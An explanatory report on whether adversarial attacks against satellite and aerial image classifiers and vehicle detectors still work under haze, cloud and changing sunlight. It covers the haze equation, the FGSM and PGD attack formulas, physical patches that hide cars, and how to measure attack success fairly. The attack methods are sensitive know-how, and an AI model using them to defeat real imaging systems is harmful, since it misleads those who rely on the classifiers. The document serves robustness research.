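# Do adversarial attacks on satellite and aerial image classifiers survive haze, cloud and changes of light?

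## Overhead images, the atmosphere and adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input designed to make a trained model give a wrong answer. In satellite and aerial images, it may be a faint pattern spread over every pixel, too weak for a person to notice, or a printed sheet laid on a roof. Overhead cameras look down through the atmosphere, and the sunlight changes between a satellite's passes over the same place, so the image that reaches the classifier may differ considerably from the one the attacker worked on. Czaja, Fendley and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, presented what they believed to be the first study of such attacks on visible-light satellite images. They expected illumination, cloud and haze to affect the attacks, as these conditions affect the classifiers. Experiments are needed to establish whether a perturbation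 designed on a clear scene still works in a hazy, cloudy or darker one, and understanding them requires some optics and some theory of attacks.

### Scenes, objects and datasets

Scene classification gives one label, such as "airport" or "forest", to a whole overhead image. Object detection draws a box around each aeroplane, car or ship and names it. Scene classification is hard even without an attacker. Huang and Hu (2026), in *Survey on Remote Sensing Scene Classification*, note that "urban" covers both dense centres and suburbs, while farmland and forest can look similar. Season, weather and light also change how a place looks.

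Much of the evidence on how weather affects attacks comes from detectors and applies only partly to classifiers. A scene classifier returns a single answer, while a detector examines many overlapping boxes at different scales, so an attack that hides a car has to succeed in every box that covers it. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, say this makes detectors harder to attack. A patch that fails against a detector in haze might therefore still fool a classifier.

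Four datasets recur in the experiments. The figures for UC Merced and NWPU-RESISC45 come from Huang and Hu, and those for Functional Map of the World come from Czaja and colleagues, who ran their attacks on it.

- UC Merced (2010): 2,100 aerial colour images of 256 × 256 pixels, in 21 scene classes.
- NWPU-RESISC45 (2017): 31,500 images of the same size, in 45 scene classes, from several countries.
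- Functional Map of the World: over a million satellite images from 200 countries, many of them repeat views of one place, with labels from 63 classes of land use and building, and with records of sun angle and cloud cover.
- Cars Overhead With Context: aerial photographs at about 15 centimetres per pixel, with the cars marked, for work on detecting and counting vehicles.

UC Merced and NWPU-RESISC45 contain separate images rather than series of the same place over time, so an experimenter who wants haze over one of their airports has to simulate it. Functional Map of the World offers real variation over time, but not much per place. In its validation set, the median series has three colour images and the longest has 41.

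### Haze and cloud

Particles in the air weaken the scene in an image by scattering some of the ground's light out of the camera's line of sight, and wash it out by scattering light from the sun and sky into that line of sight. *Haze Visibility Enhancement* (Li, You and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes haze, made of dry particles such as dust and smoke with radii of about 0.01 to 1 micrometre, from fog, made of water droplets of 1 to 10 micrometres close to the ground. Haze can look brownish or yellowish, while fog mostly takes the colour of the light around it.

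Thin cloud behaves much like haze. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Sensing Image Dehazing*, group the two because a thin layer of droplets is semi-transparent and only weakens the information from the ground. They put thick cloud and cloud shadow in a separate category, where the loss of information is irreversible. But thick cloud and shadow affect an attack placed on the ground differently. Thick cloud overhead hides the pattern completely. A cloud's shadow usually falls to the side of the cloud, so a patch can lie in deep shade while the air between it and the sensor is clear.

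The usual model of haze, which goes back to Koschmieder's law, is a weighted average:

I = tJ + (1 − t)A

Here I is the brightness that the sensor records at a pixel and J is the brightness of the same pixel in the clear scene. The transmission t is the share of light from the ground that reaches the sensor without being scattered, from 0 to 1. The airlight A is the brightness of the scattered light, and it is what the pixel would show if the haze hid the ground completely. (Terms vary: Zhou and colleagues call A the atmospheric light and keep "airlight" for the whole product (1 − t)A.)

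Take a dark roof with J = 0.2 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), under haze with A = 0.9 and t = 0.5. The sensor records

I = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.10 + 0.45 = 0.55.

The dark roof has become mid-grey. A paler pavement beside it, with J = 0.6, comes out at 0.75. The two surfaces differ by 0.4 in the clear scene and by 0.2 in the haze. *Single Image Dehazing Using Scene Depth Ordering* (2024) uses the rearrangement I − A = t(J − A), which shows why. All pixels under the same haze move the same fraction of the way towards the airlight, so the difference between any two of them shrinks by the factor t.

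t depends on how much haze the light crosses. Each thin layer of haze removes a fixed fraction of the light that enters it, so the light decreases exponentially with distance, t = e^(−βd), where β is the scattering strength of the air and d is the length of the light's path through it. Half the light gets through when βd is about 0.69. If the haze doubles, only a quarter gets through, and the roof and the pavement come out at 0.725 and 0.825, a difference of only 0.1.

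A satellite looking almost straight down is nearly the same distance from everything in the frame, so one value of t is a fair first approximation for the whole image if the haze is even. In a photograph taken from a street, by contrast, d differs from object to object and the haze thickens towards the horizon.

Overhead haze tends to be patchy, with irregular edges, so t varies across the image. The airlight, A, can vary too, so *PRISM* (2026), a paper on removing real-world haze, replaces the single value of A with a map of values. According to the paper, using a single value causes errors about the scattered light to end up in the estimate of t or of the scene.

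The simple form of the equation also treats all colours alike. Li and colleagues justify this by assuming that the particles are large compared with the wavelength of light, which is roughly 0.4 to 0.7 micrometres for visible light. The assumption suits fog droplets well but, by their own figures, suits fine haze rather badly. Small particles scatter blue light more than red, so t should differ between the colour channels in fine haze. Evidence from real images supports this. Zhou and colleagues report complex colour distortions and spectral shifts in RRSHID, a collection of 3,053 pairs of real hazy and clear satellite images. The clear image in each pair was taken one to three months before or after the hazy one, so the ground may have changed. Synthetic haze avoids this problem but simplifies the atmosphere.

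Finally, the haze model has no term for the sensor. Electronic noise does not shrink with t, so it becomes larger relative to the scene's contrast as haze reduces that contrast. Rounding has a similar effect. An ordinary 8-bit image stores 256 brightness levels. Two surfaces that differ by one level in clear air differ by half a level at t = 0.5, and may be stored as the same value.

### Sun and exposure

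Changes of light alter J before haze has any effect. Direct sunlight on flat ground varies with the sine of the sun's elevation, so a flat roof gets about 40 per cent as much with the sun 20 degrees above the horizon as at 60 degrees, and the longer path through the air reduces this further. The shadow of a ten-metre building also lengthens, from about 6 metres to 27, which is enough to cover a patch on the neighbouring car park that was in full sun in another season.

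A low sun also worsens the haze. Sunlight crosses the atmosphere on the way down as well as on the way up. *Measuring Atmospheric Scattering from Digital Images of Urban Scenery* (2014) notes, in describing a model for satellite images, that more of the atmosphere contributes scattered light as either the sun or the satellite moves away from the point overhead. The same air can therefore give a clear image at one sun or satellite angle and a hazy one at another.

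Exposure is simpler, because a change in camera gain multiplies all brightnesses by a constant. Values that would exceed 1 stay at 1, which erases detail in bright surfaces. Halving the exposure takes the roof and pavement from 0.2 and 0.6 to 0.1 and 0.3. The gap between them is 0.2, as it was under haze with t = 0.5, but the picture is dark rather than pale. Uniform grey haze reduces contrast and adds a constant to every brightness, so experiments that alter only brightness and contrast are closer to haze than they may look.

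### How attackers compute a perturbation

Here f is the classifier, x is an image with true label y, and δ is the perturbation. An untargeted attack succeeds if f(x + δ) is any label other than y. A targeted attack succeeds only if f(x + δ) is a particular wrong label ℓ, such as "forest" for an airport. Czaja and colleagues instead define untargeted success as any change from the classifier's original answer. The two definitions agree whenever that answer was right, but in bad weather it may be wrong.

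In a white-box attack the attacker has the model's parameters, while in a black-box attack the attacker lacks them and can at most send images to the model and receive either scores for each label or the label alone. Vassilev and colleagues say that recent black-box methods typically need under a thousand queries. They consider black-box attacks more practical and white-box attacks a test against the worst case.

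The attacker also has a budget, which limits how much δ may change the image. The most common budget is a cap ε on the change to any single pixel value. If ε = 8/255, each colour value of each pixel may move up or down by at most eight of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. A patch has a different kind of budget, which lets the attacker choose any colours inside the patch's outline but change nothing outside it.

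Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attribute the large effect of small brightness changes on a classifier to the number of pixels in an image. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying every input value by a weight and adding up the results. If the attacker moves each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, all the changes push the score the same way, and the total shift is ε times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs. A UC Merced image has 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 inputs. With weights of size 0.01 and a change of a single 8-bit step, the score moves by about 7.7. Random noise of the same strength would mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.02. The perturbation therefore works almost entirely because it matches the signs of the model's weights, pixel by pixel, and hardly at all because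 of its size. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same method to work. On GoogLeNet, a well-known classifier of ordinary photographs, a change equivalent to the smallest 8-bit step caused a panda to be classified as a "gibbon".

Their method is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the label y. The gradient ∇ₓL measures how the loss responds to a small increase in each pixel value. FGSM uses only the sign of each response and changes every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. A targeted attack instead lowers the loss for the wanted label ℓ. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) writes this as x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, ℓ)).

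Because a network is not really linear, the best direction changes along the way. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)))

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. A single step with α = ε, starting at x, is FGSM. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from up to 100,000 random points around the same image, using handwritten digits and small photographs. The runs ended at different perturbations with very similar losses. Mądry and colleagues therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD, which has become a standard benchmark.

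Both formulas take the gradient at one image, or at points close to it. If x is a clear scene, the calculation does not depend on how that scene would look in November or under smoke.

### Transfer across models and across conditions

An attacker who doesn't know the target's parameters can train a substitute model, run PGD on it, and hope that the resulting examples also fool the target. Most papers use "transferability" in this sense. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, define it as the ability of examples made to fool one model to fool others too. Vassilev and colleagues use the word in the same way, and cite one explanation, that different models learn partly overlapping decision boundaries.

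In transfer across conditions, the image changes while the model may stay the same. For example, a perturbation designed under a clear sky may be used in haze, or one designed at noon may be used in evening light. Decision boundaries shared between models give no reason to expect an attack to survive these changes. A patch could fool five networks in sunshine and none in haze, or only one network but in every kind of weather. If an experiment changes the model and the weather together and the attack fails, the result cannot show which change stopped it.

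In *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026) promise "transferability and robustness" for an attack that uses computed artificial fog. By transferability they mean success against other networks, and by robustness they mainly mean survival of JPEG compression and image filters. The title is easy to misread, because neither term refers to a change of weather between designing the attack and testing it.

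Attackers who want a perturbation to work across conditions can use a general method called expectation over transformation. They generate many random versions of the scene, such as shifted, rescaled or noisy ones, and choose the perturbation that performs best on average. How well this works depends on the range of versions. Czaja and colleagues warn that modelling all the physics exactly is unrealistic in most cases, so they used repeated real images of the same place as samples of what the satellite might see.

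### Where the perturbation enters

A pattern on the ground is part of the scene. If J′ is the scene with the pattern in it, the sensor records I = tJ′ + (1 − t)A, and the haze, light and electronics affect the pattern just as they affect the tarmac around it. An attacker can hardly make a faint change to every pixel from the ground. Czaja and colleagues note that one image from the IKONOS satellite can span 11.3 kilometres, and conclude that a practical attack will cover only a few areas of modest size, or patches. The available materials limit the colours, and the attacker has to use the same design for every later pass, whatever the weather.

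An attacker with access to the stored image can add the perturbation δ after capture, so the classifier receives I = tJ + (1 − t)A + δ. Haze weakens the scene but not δ. Because the attacker can compute δ from the hazy image itself, transfer across conditions hardly matters unless δ is fixed in advance. This is the case with a universal perturbation, a single pattern meant to work on most images, and when later processing alters the file's brightness or contrast.

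Some experiments mix these cases by perturbing every pixel of a clear image and then adding simulated haze, which gives t(J + δ) + (1 − t)A. The haze comes after the perturbation, as it would for a pattern on the ground, but nobody could put this kind of δ on the ground. These tests are good evidence about how fragile the pattern is, but weaker evidence about attacks that a person could carry out.

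Attacks can also imitate the atmosphere. *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2024) observes that most attacks on overhead images add perturbations or patches, and proposes using clouds instead, since they occur naturally in such images. The fog method of Zhuang and colleagues blends a fog layer F into the image x by x′ = λF + (1 − λ)x. This is the haze equation with t replaced by 1 − λ and A replaced by F. Models of patchy haze usually keep A constant and let t vary, whereas here λ is constant over the whole image and all the variation is in the fog layer, whose shape the attacker optimises. Nobody can arrange real fog to a computed pattern, so in practice the attacker still alters the image file, as with FGSM or PGD. The main difference from those methods is the perturbation budget, which allows large changes to pixels provided that the result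 looks like weather.

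## How transfer across conditions is measured

To measure transfer across conditions, an experimenter designs a perturbation under one image condition, such as clear air, and tests it under both that condition and another, such as haze. Suppose an attack fools a classifier on 90 per cent of the clear images and 60 per cent of the hazy ones. Haze causes errors without any attack, and so can any bright square that covers part of the scene, so the attack may not have kept two-thirds of its effect. The experiment therefore also needs scores for unattacked images and for a control, in both conditions. The control is a random pattern of the same size in the same place for a patch, or random noise of the same strength for a perturbation spread over the whole image.

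### Design conditions and test conditions

| What the image contains | Tested in clear air | Tested in haze |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | Errors the classifier makes anyway | Errors with haze alone |
| Control pattern | Errors from covering or noise | Errors from covering or noise, plus haze |
| Attack designed in clear air | Success in the design condition | Transfer from clear air to haze |
| Attack designed in haze | Transfer from haze to clear air | Success in the design condition |
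| Attack designed with weather augmentation | What the attacker loses in clear air by allowing for haze | What the attacker gains in haze |

Comparing a clear-air attack with one designed on hazy images helps to explain why the clear-air attack sometimes fails in haze. Suppose the clear-air attack succeeds on 60 per cent of hazy images. If the haze-designed attack does no better, haze makes this classifier harder to fool whatever the attack's design. If it reaches 90 per cent, the problem is the clear-air design, and weather augmentation might fix it.

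Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, used part of this layout to test patches that hide cars from a detector. They optimised some patches under random changes of size, angle, brightness and contrast, and others under these changes plus simulated weather. They then tested both kinds, along with random control patches, on images with and without simulated weather. The controls were useful because random patterns alone lowered the detector's confidence in the cars by 22 to 51 per cent on average. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, used the same layout and added a row for unpatched images, where simulated weather alone cut the detector's accuracy by about two-fifths.

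In *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection*, Mei, Lian and colleagues (2023) tested 23 scene classifiers on fog, rain, snow and four kinds of image noise, each at five intensities, and also on several pixel attacks. They did not combine the attacks with the other conditions, so their results don't show how the classifiers would behave on an attacked image that is also foggy.

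### Success rates for classifiers

The attack success rate, S, is the share of correctly classified images that the attack turns into errors:

S = (images right without the attack and wrong with it) / (images right without the attack)

Zhuang and colleagues use this form and leave out images that the model misclassifies even without the attack. For a targeted attack, the numerator counts only images that receive the attacker's chosen label. Haze alone is less likely to produce a label chosen in advance than to produce an error of any kind, so targeted success is better evidence that the attack is responsible. Czaja and colleagues report both the share of images that received the target label and the share that received any wrong label.

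In haze, "right without the attack" can refer to the clear image or to the hazy one. If it refers to the clear image, S includes every error that haze alone would have caused. Zhuang and colleagues count this way for their fog attack, so their success rate includes errors that ordinary fog of the same density would cause. They measure those errors separately by adding fog of increasing density without optimising its shape.

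The adjusted success rate takes the unattacked hazy image as its starting point:

S_adj = (images right in haze without the attack and wrong in haze with it) / (images right in haze without the attack)

The formula has a precedent in work on road signs. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017) describes tests of printed posters and stickers, and counts an attack as successful only if the classifier recognised the unaltered sign from the same distance and angle. In its main tests the classifier recognised every unaltered sign, so this correction did not change the results. It could change them for an image of an airport in haze, which the classifier may get wrong even without an attack.

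### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A classifier labels 950 of 1,000 clear images correctly. With haze alone, it misclassifies 150 of those 950, leaving 800 correct. With both the attack and the haze, it misclassifies 630 of the 950.

| | Wrong with attack and haze | Right with attack and haze | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with haze alone | 500 | 300 | 800 |
| Wrong with haze alone | 130 | 20 | 150 |
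| Total | 630 | 320 | 950 |

The apparent success rate is 630/950, or 66.3 per cent. But 130 of the 630 errors are on images that the classifier already got wrong because of haze alone. That leaves 500 errors among the 800 images it classified correctly in haze, so the adjusted rate is 62.5 per cent.

The correction is small here, but calculating it requires the result for each image, not just the totals. If all 150 images spoiled by haze had been among the 630, the adjusted rate would be 480/800, or 60 per cent. If none had been, it would be 630/800, or 78.8 per cent. Subtracting 150 from 630 and dividing by 950 gives 50.5 per cent, which is below this range.

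The owner of the classifier may want the 66.3 per cent, which is how often the classifier fails on these images when the attack and the haze coincide. The 62.5 per cent better measures what the attack adds, though it still includes the effect of covering part of the scene. If a random patch made the classifier misclassify 80 of the same 800 hazy images, or 10 per cent, the optimised pattern would account for the remaining 52.5 percentage points.

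### Destruction rate and retention

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed ordinary and attacked images, photographed the printouts with a phone, and gave the photographs to a classifier. To measure how many attacks stopped working, they defined the destruction rate:

d = Σ C(x) · [1 − C(x′)] · C(T(x′)) / Σ C(x) · [1 − C(x′)]

Here x is the original image, x′ is the attacked one, and T is any transformation, such as photographing a printout or adding haze. C is 1 if the classifier labels the image correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The denominator counts the images on which the attack worked before the transformation, and the numerator counts how many of those the classifier labels correctly after it. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) applies the same measure to viewing distance. If d rises when the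 camera moves, the perturbation is less effective at the new distance.

The destruction rate has the same weakness as the unadjusted success rate. If T alone would have made the classifier get an image wrong, the formula still counts the attack on it as having survived. In one test, Kurakin and colleagues selected 102 images that the classifier got right when clean and confidently wrong under an FGSM attack with a budget of 16 brightness steps out of 255. After photography, the classifier got only 5.1 per cent of the attacked images right, so d was 5.1 per cent and the attack looked very durable. But the classifier also got 18.2 per cent of the photographs of clean images wrong, so photography alone would probably have caused some of the errors counted as surviving attacks.

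Comparing total accuracy can hide changes in both directions. With the same attack on randomly chosen images, the classifier got 36.3 per cent of the attacked images right before photography and 36.4 per cent after it, even though the destruction rate was 12.5 per cent. Some attacks had stopped working, but photography had also made the classifier fail on other attacked images that it had previously got right.

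The destruction rate also depends on which images are tested. For an attack that takes many small steps, much like PGD, it was 40.4 per cent on random images and 60.0 per cent on images where the attack had worked with high confidence. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that such attacks reach high confidence through fine adjustments between pixels, which the camera then destroys. For single-step FGSM, the rate was higher on random images, at 12.5 per cent, than on the high-confidence ones, at 5.1 per cent. Testing only the most successful clear-air attacks in haze could therefore overstate or understate how well attacks in general survive.

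Retention is simpler:

R = success rate in condition B / success rate in condition A

Suppose the attack in the invented example fools the classifier on 855 of the 950 clear images, or 90 per cent. Retention is then 62.5/90, or 0.69, with the adjusted rate in haze, and 0.74 with the unadjusted one. If the classifier gets 250 of the 855 right again in haze, the destruction rate is 250/855, or 29 per cent. One minus the destruction rate is 0.71, close to retention but not equal. The destruction rate covers only images on which the attack worked in clear air, while retention also includes images on which it began to work in haze.

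Retention compares an adjusted rate based on 800 images with a clear-air rate based on 950. The 800 that are still classified correctly in haze are probably the easier ones, so it is fairer to calculate both rates on those 800. Retention also does not measure how strong an attack is. An attack whose success rate falls from 10 per cent to 9 has a retention of 0.9 but still fails on 91 per cent of images.

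### Scores for detectors

A detector may find a car with more or less confidence, so Du and colleagues measured the change in its objectness score. This is a number from 0 to 1 for how confident the detector is that a box contains an object. Their measure for digital tests is the average objectness reduction rate:

AORR = average of (s − s′)/s over all the cars

Here, s is a car's score without the patch and s′ is its score with it. A fall from 0.9 to 0.27 counts as a reduction of 0.7. Du and colleagues included only cars that the detector had found with a score of at least 0.5 before they added the patch, and removed false detections by hand. Similarly, in their digital attacks on detectors, Mei and colleagues treated the detections in the clean images as the full set, so that an object the detector had always missed could not count as a success. For a test in haze, s should come from the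 unpatched image in the same haze. Otherwise AORR includes the fall in confidence that haze causes by itself.

AORR measures how far objectness scores fall on average, not the share of cars the detector misses. With a detection threshold of 0.5, the detector still finds a car whose score falls 42 per cent, from 0.95 to 0.55, but misses one whose score falls only 18 per cent, from 0.55 to 0.45. The choice of measure can therefore change a study's conclusion. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, patches optimised without simulated weather appear more effective when judged by AORR, but those optimised with it appear more effective when judged by mean average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy.

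AORR needs the same image with and without the patch. Outdoors that is hardly possible, because, as Woo and Lee point out, the light, the camera and the car's position all shift between shots. Du and colleagues therefore compared averages over two sets of video frames:

OSR = mean score in frames with the patch / mean score in frames without it

NDR(τ) = share of patched frames with a score of at least τ / share of unpatched frames with a score of at least τ

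The objectness score ratio (OSR) and the normalised detection rate (NDR) both fall as the attack gets stronger, whereas AORR rises. In another invented example, a car scores 0.9 in every unpatched frame. With the patch, it scores 0.6 in half the frames and 0.2 in the other half. The mean patched score is 0.4, so OSR is 0.4/0.9, or 0.44. NDR is 0.5 at a threshold of 0.5, but 1 at a threshold of 0.1 and 0 at a threshold of 0.7, so it is worth plotting over a range of thresholds, as Du and colleagues did. When sun is compared with shade, the patched and unpatched frames in each ratio should come from the same light.

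### Sources of degraded images

| Source | What stays the same | What else may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated haze or weather filters | Ground, viewing angle and alignment | Nothing on the ground, but the haze may be unrealistic |
| Paired real images, clear and hazy | Place | Date, season, sun and exact alignment |
| Repeated satellite passes | Place | Season, sun, viewing angle, alignment and the ground itself |
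| Field trials | Printed patch and target | Camera position, movement and background |

Of these methods, only simulation gives exactly the same scene in both conditions, so it suits measures that track each image across conditions. Its results depend on the filter, however. For each image, Woo and Lee chose with equal probability between brightening, darkening, snow, rain, fog, autumn colours and no change. About one image in seven in their weather test therefore has fog, and about as many are unchanged, so a single score over the whole mixture gives little information about any one condition. Their fog filter also overlays semi-transparent white circles and then blurs the image. The haze equation contains no blur, so if an attack fails under this filter, the blur may be the cause. They applied the filter after pasting the patch, so it altered the patch along with the scene, as real weather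 would.

Zhuang and colleagues removed the "cloud" class from NWPU-RESISC45 before adding fog, because fog would make other scenes look like cloud. That left 30,800 images in 44 classes.

Haze-removal researchers have produced more careful simulations. *IncepDeHazeGAN* (2026) describes Haze1k as synthetic haze over clear images from the Chinese satellite GF-2, with test sets for thin, moderate and thick haze. Each test set has only 45 images, so a success rate near 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. In *DehazeMamba*, Zhao et al. (2025) took the shapes of real clouds from one satellite's images, used a neural network to turn them into haze patterns, and laid these over clear images from another satellite. The haze therefore has a realistic outline, and the ground is the same in the clear and hazy versions.

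In *Real-World Remote Sensing Image Dehazing*, Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2025) built RRSHID, a collection of real hazy and clear image pairs. They found places that a satellite had photographed in both conditions between 2021 and 2023, and cropped the overlapping areas. They report that haze-removal methods developed on synthetic haze often do much worse on real images. But their results suggest that the months between the two images in a pair may matter. On a similarity scale where identical images score 1, their method's restored images scored 0.62 against the clear references in thin haze and 0.72 in thick haze. If haze were the main difference between the images in a pair, thin haze should be the easier case. Changes on the ground or imperfect alignment could explain the result, although the thick-haze scenes may just have less detail.

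The haze levels in RRSHID also need careful interpretation. Zhu and colleagues estimated them from the darkest colour values in each neighbourhood of the image, which haze makes brighter. Pale ground such as desert or snow also raises these values, as they acknowledge when discussing the method's use for haze removal. Their three levels contain a quarter, a half and a quarter of the pairs, so "thick" means the top quarter of this collection by that measure, not a fixed transmission.

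The distinction between real and synthetic pairs is not always clear. RICE-1 contains 500 pairs of cloudy and cloudless images, made by changing the cloud-layer setting in Google Earth. Zhou and colleagues call the collection real-world, while Zhu and colleagues call it synthetic. If the setting only draws clouds over the same picture, the ground matches perfectly but the clouds are only as realistic as the software makes them. Zhou and colleagues also list HRSI, which has 796 real hazy images without haze-free counterparts. An experimenter could paste a patch into these and calculate an adjusted rate in haze, but calculating retention would mean comparing images of different places.

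Experimenters who paste a patch into a real hazy image seldom know the t and A needed to haze the patch like the ground around it. An unhazed patch has an unfair advantage, as does any perturbation added after the image is captured.

The same problem affects tests on repeated satellite passes. Czaja and colleagues rescaled their patch to the resolution of each image but did not adjust its colours for light or haze. Their experiment therefore tests the effect of changes in the surrounding scene more than changes in how the patch itself looks. They also limited the test to good conditions. Each place needed at least eight images taken within 30 degrees of straight down, with less than 20 per cent cloud cover and the sun at least 60 degrees above the horizon, which left 66 series. Even in these, the images of one place did not line up exactly, so the patch moved slightly between passes, and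 crops grew or disappeared. If the attack fails on a later pass, any of these changes may be responsible.

Field trials test a real patch under real light, but each observation is hard to obtain. Du and colleagues filmed three cars from a tenth-floor balcony and from a drone. Aviation permits, staffing and the weather prevented them from testing every combination of sun, shade and movement. Their street footage contains 4,699 frames with patches, but at 25 frames per second this is about three minutes of video, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The number of cars and lighting conditions is therefore a better measure of the amount of evidence than the number of frames.

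Low-altitude trials are also poorly suited to testing the effects of haze. Suppose an even layer of haze one kilometre deep lets half the ground's light through to a satellite. A drone at 60 metres, the height Du and colleagues used, has only 6 per cent of that layer beneath it, so t for its camera is about 0.96. Mei and colleagues ran their physical tests at a scale of 1:400, with the camera closer still. Such trials can show how sun and shade affect a patch, but on a hazy day they would reproduce very little of the haze's effect on a satellite image.

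## How much haze, cloud and light alone reduce accuracy

Haze, cloud and changes of light make classifiers fail even without an attack, and the size of the effect varies widely between models. In one recent benchmark, the same simulated haze reduced one scene classifier's accuracy by 1.4 percentage points and another's by 44. No single correction for weather fits every model, so an experimenter who tests an attack in haze also has to measure the particular model's accuracy in haze without the attack.

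### Scene classifiers in haze and cloud

Those two figures come from *REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025), which tested Earth-observation foundation models, large networks trained on huge image collections and then adapted to particular tasks. For scene classification, Li and colleagues used AID, a set of 10,000 aerial images in 30 classes. They trained the models on 8,000 clear images and tested them on the other 2,000, both clear and with 12 simulated corruptions at five severity levels each.

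Three of the corruptions concern the atmosphere and light.

- Haze mixes the image with a white layer, whose share rises from 0.2 to 0.6. This is the haze equation with A = 1 and t falling from 0.8 to 0.4.
- Cloud adds patches shaped by Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern, and covers more of the image at each level.
- Brightness and contrast change together. The contrast factor c falls from 1 to 0.2 while a brightness offset b rises from 0 to 0.4.

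The last of these filters is in effect a second haze, if it scales the image before adding the offset. It then computes I = cJ + b, where b equals 0.5(1 − c) at every level. This is the haze equation with a mid-grey airlight of 0.5 and a transmission t, equal to c, that falls from 1 to 0.2. The filter doesn't dim the scene or move any shadows, so it is a poor test of changes in sunlight. Its mildest level also leaves the image unaltered, which raises the average score.

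The table gives the percentage of test images that seven of the models classified correctly, averaged over the five levels.

| Model | Training | Clear | Haze | Cloud | Brightness and contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SatMAE | Masked images | 72.1 | 28.3 | 59.6 | 44.8 |
| RVSA | Masked images | 84.6 | 49.2 | 77.3 | 56.8 |
| SatMAE++ | Masked images | 91.4 | 62.6 | 82.6 | 64.6 |
| SATLAS | Masked images | 90.9 | 80.5 | 84.3 | 82.5 |
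| RemoteCLIP, smaller version | Images and captions | 96.9 | 87.5 | 95.4 | 90.8 |
| GeoRSCLIP, larger version | Images and captions | 97.4 | 96.0 | 96.5 | 96.3 |
| SkySenseGPT | Language model | 87.4 | 87.7 | 87.9 | 87.7 |

Models in the "masked images" group learn by filling in hidden parts of images, and those in the "captions" group learn by matching images to text. Li and colleagues suggest that filling in pixels makes a network depend on fine local detail, while matching images to text teaches it broader features that survive corruption. Size also matters. The larger version of RemoteCLIP lost 2.1 points in haze, and the smaller one lost 9.4. SkySenseGPT, which joins an image encoder to a language model, did slightly better in bad conditions than in clear air, but the difference was too small to be meaningful.

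These baseline losses can be much larger than the effect of an attack. Suppose someone tests a perturbation that has no effect and reports the unadjusted success rate. On SatMAE, that rate would be at least 61 per cent, because accuracy fell by 43.7 points from 72.1. On the larger GeoRSCLIP, it could be as little as 1.4 per cent.

Cloud reduced accuracy much more in a newer test that used heavier cloud. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) added a simple linear classifier to each of 16 fixed image encoders and tested them on four scene datasets, including NWPU-RESISC45. The simulated clouds, with matching shadows, cover about 20 per cent of the pixels at level 1 and the whole image at level 5. Mean accuracy fell from 84 per cent in clear images to 34 per cent at level 3 and 15 per cent at level 5, where random guessing would get about 7 per cent. The largest cloud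 loss among REOBench's scene classifiers, averaged over its levels, was 12.5 points. Both teams built their clouds from Perlin noise, so coverage and opacity probably explain much of the difference, although the datasets and most of the models also differ.

At 15 per cent accuracy, the adjusted success rate is hard to use. Without an attack, the classifier would still get only about 150 of 1,000 test images right, and a success rate near 50 per cent on those would have a margin of error of about 8 points. At full coverage, it may be impossible to tell the correct label from the image.

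A model's score on clear images is only a rough guide to how it will rank against other models on cloudy ones. Lehmann and colleagues ranked 16 encoders on clear images and again at cloud level 3. The correlation between the two rankings (Kendall's τ) was 0.39, which means that about 70 per cent of pairs kept their order. Encoders trained on satellite or aerial images were no more stable than those trained on ordinary photographs.

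The encoders trained on overhead images were also more overconfident under cloud. On the two datasets with only ordinary colour images, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy was about 0.02 for both groups in clear images. At cloud level 3, it rose to 0.44 for these encoders and 0.25 for the others. A confident wrong answer on a cloudy image is therefore weak evidence of tampering.

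### From thin fog to dense fog

Averages over severity levels don't show how severe the conditions must be before a classifier starts to fail. Zhuang and colleagues measured this before optimising any fog for their attack. They trained eight widely used convolutional networks, from AlexNet to EfficientNet-B0, on clear images from UC Merced and NWPU-RESISC45. The networks classified between 88 and 96 per cent of clear test images correctly. The researchers then blended in ordinary simulated fog and raised its share, λ, from 0 to 0.9, which lowered t from 1 to 0.1.

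Accuracy declined gradually up to λ = 0.6 and sharply beyond it. At λ = 0.6, most of the networks still kept over 90 per cent of their clear-air accuracy, so one that scored 95 per cent in clear air could be down to about 86 per cent. Zhuang and colleagues chose this density for their attack, so its baseline should include this loss.

The bend in the curve is less surprising in terms of contrast. Raising λ from 0 to 0.6 divides the scene's contrast by 2.5, and raising it from there to 0.9 divides it by another 4. The fog also adds its own texture. At the paper's standard whiteness setting, the fog pattern has a weight of 0.8λ in the image and the scene has a weight of 1 − λ, so the pattern has 1.2 times the scene's weight at λ = 0.6 and 7.2 times at 0.9. A perfectly even haze would reduce contrast by the same amount without adding a pattern, so the threshold of 0.6 may not apply to it.

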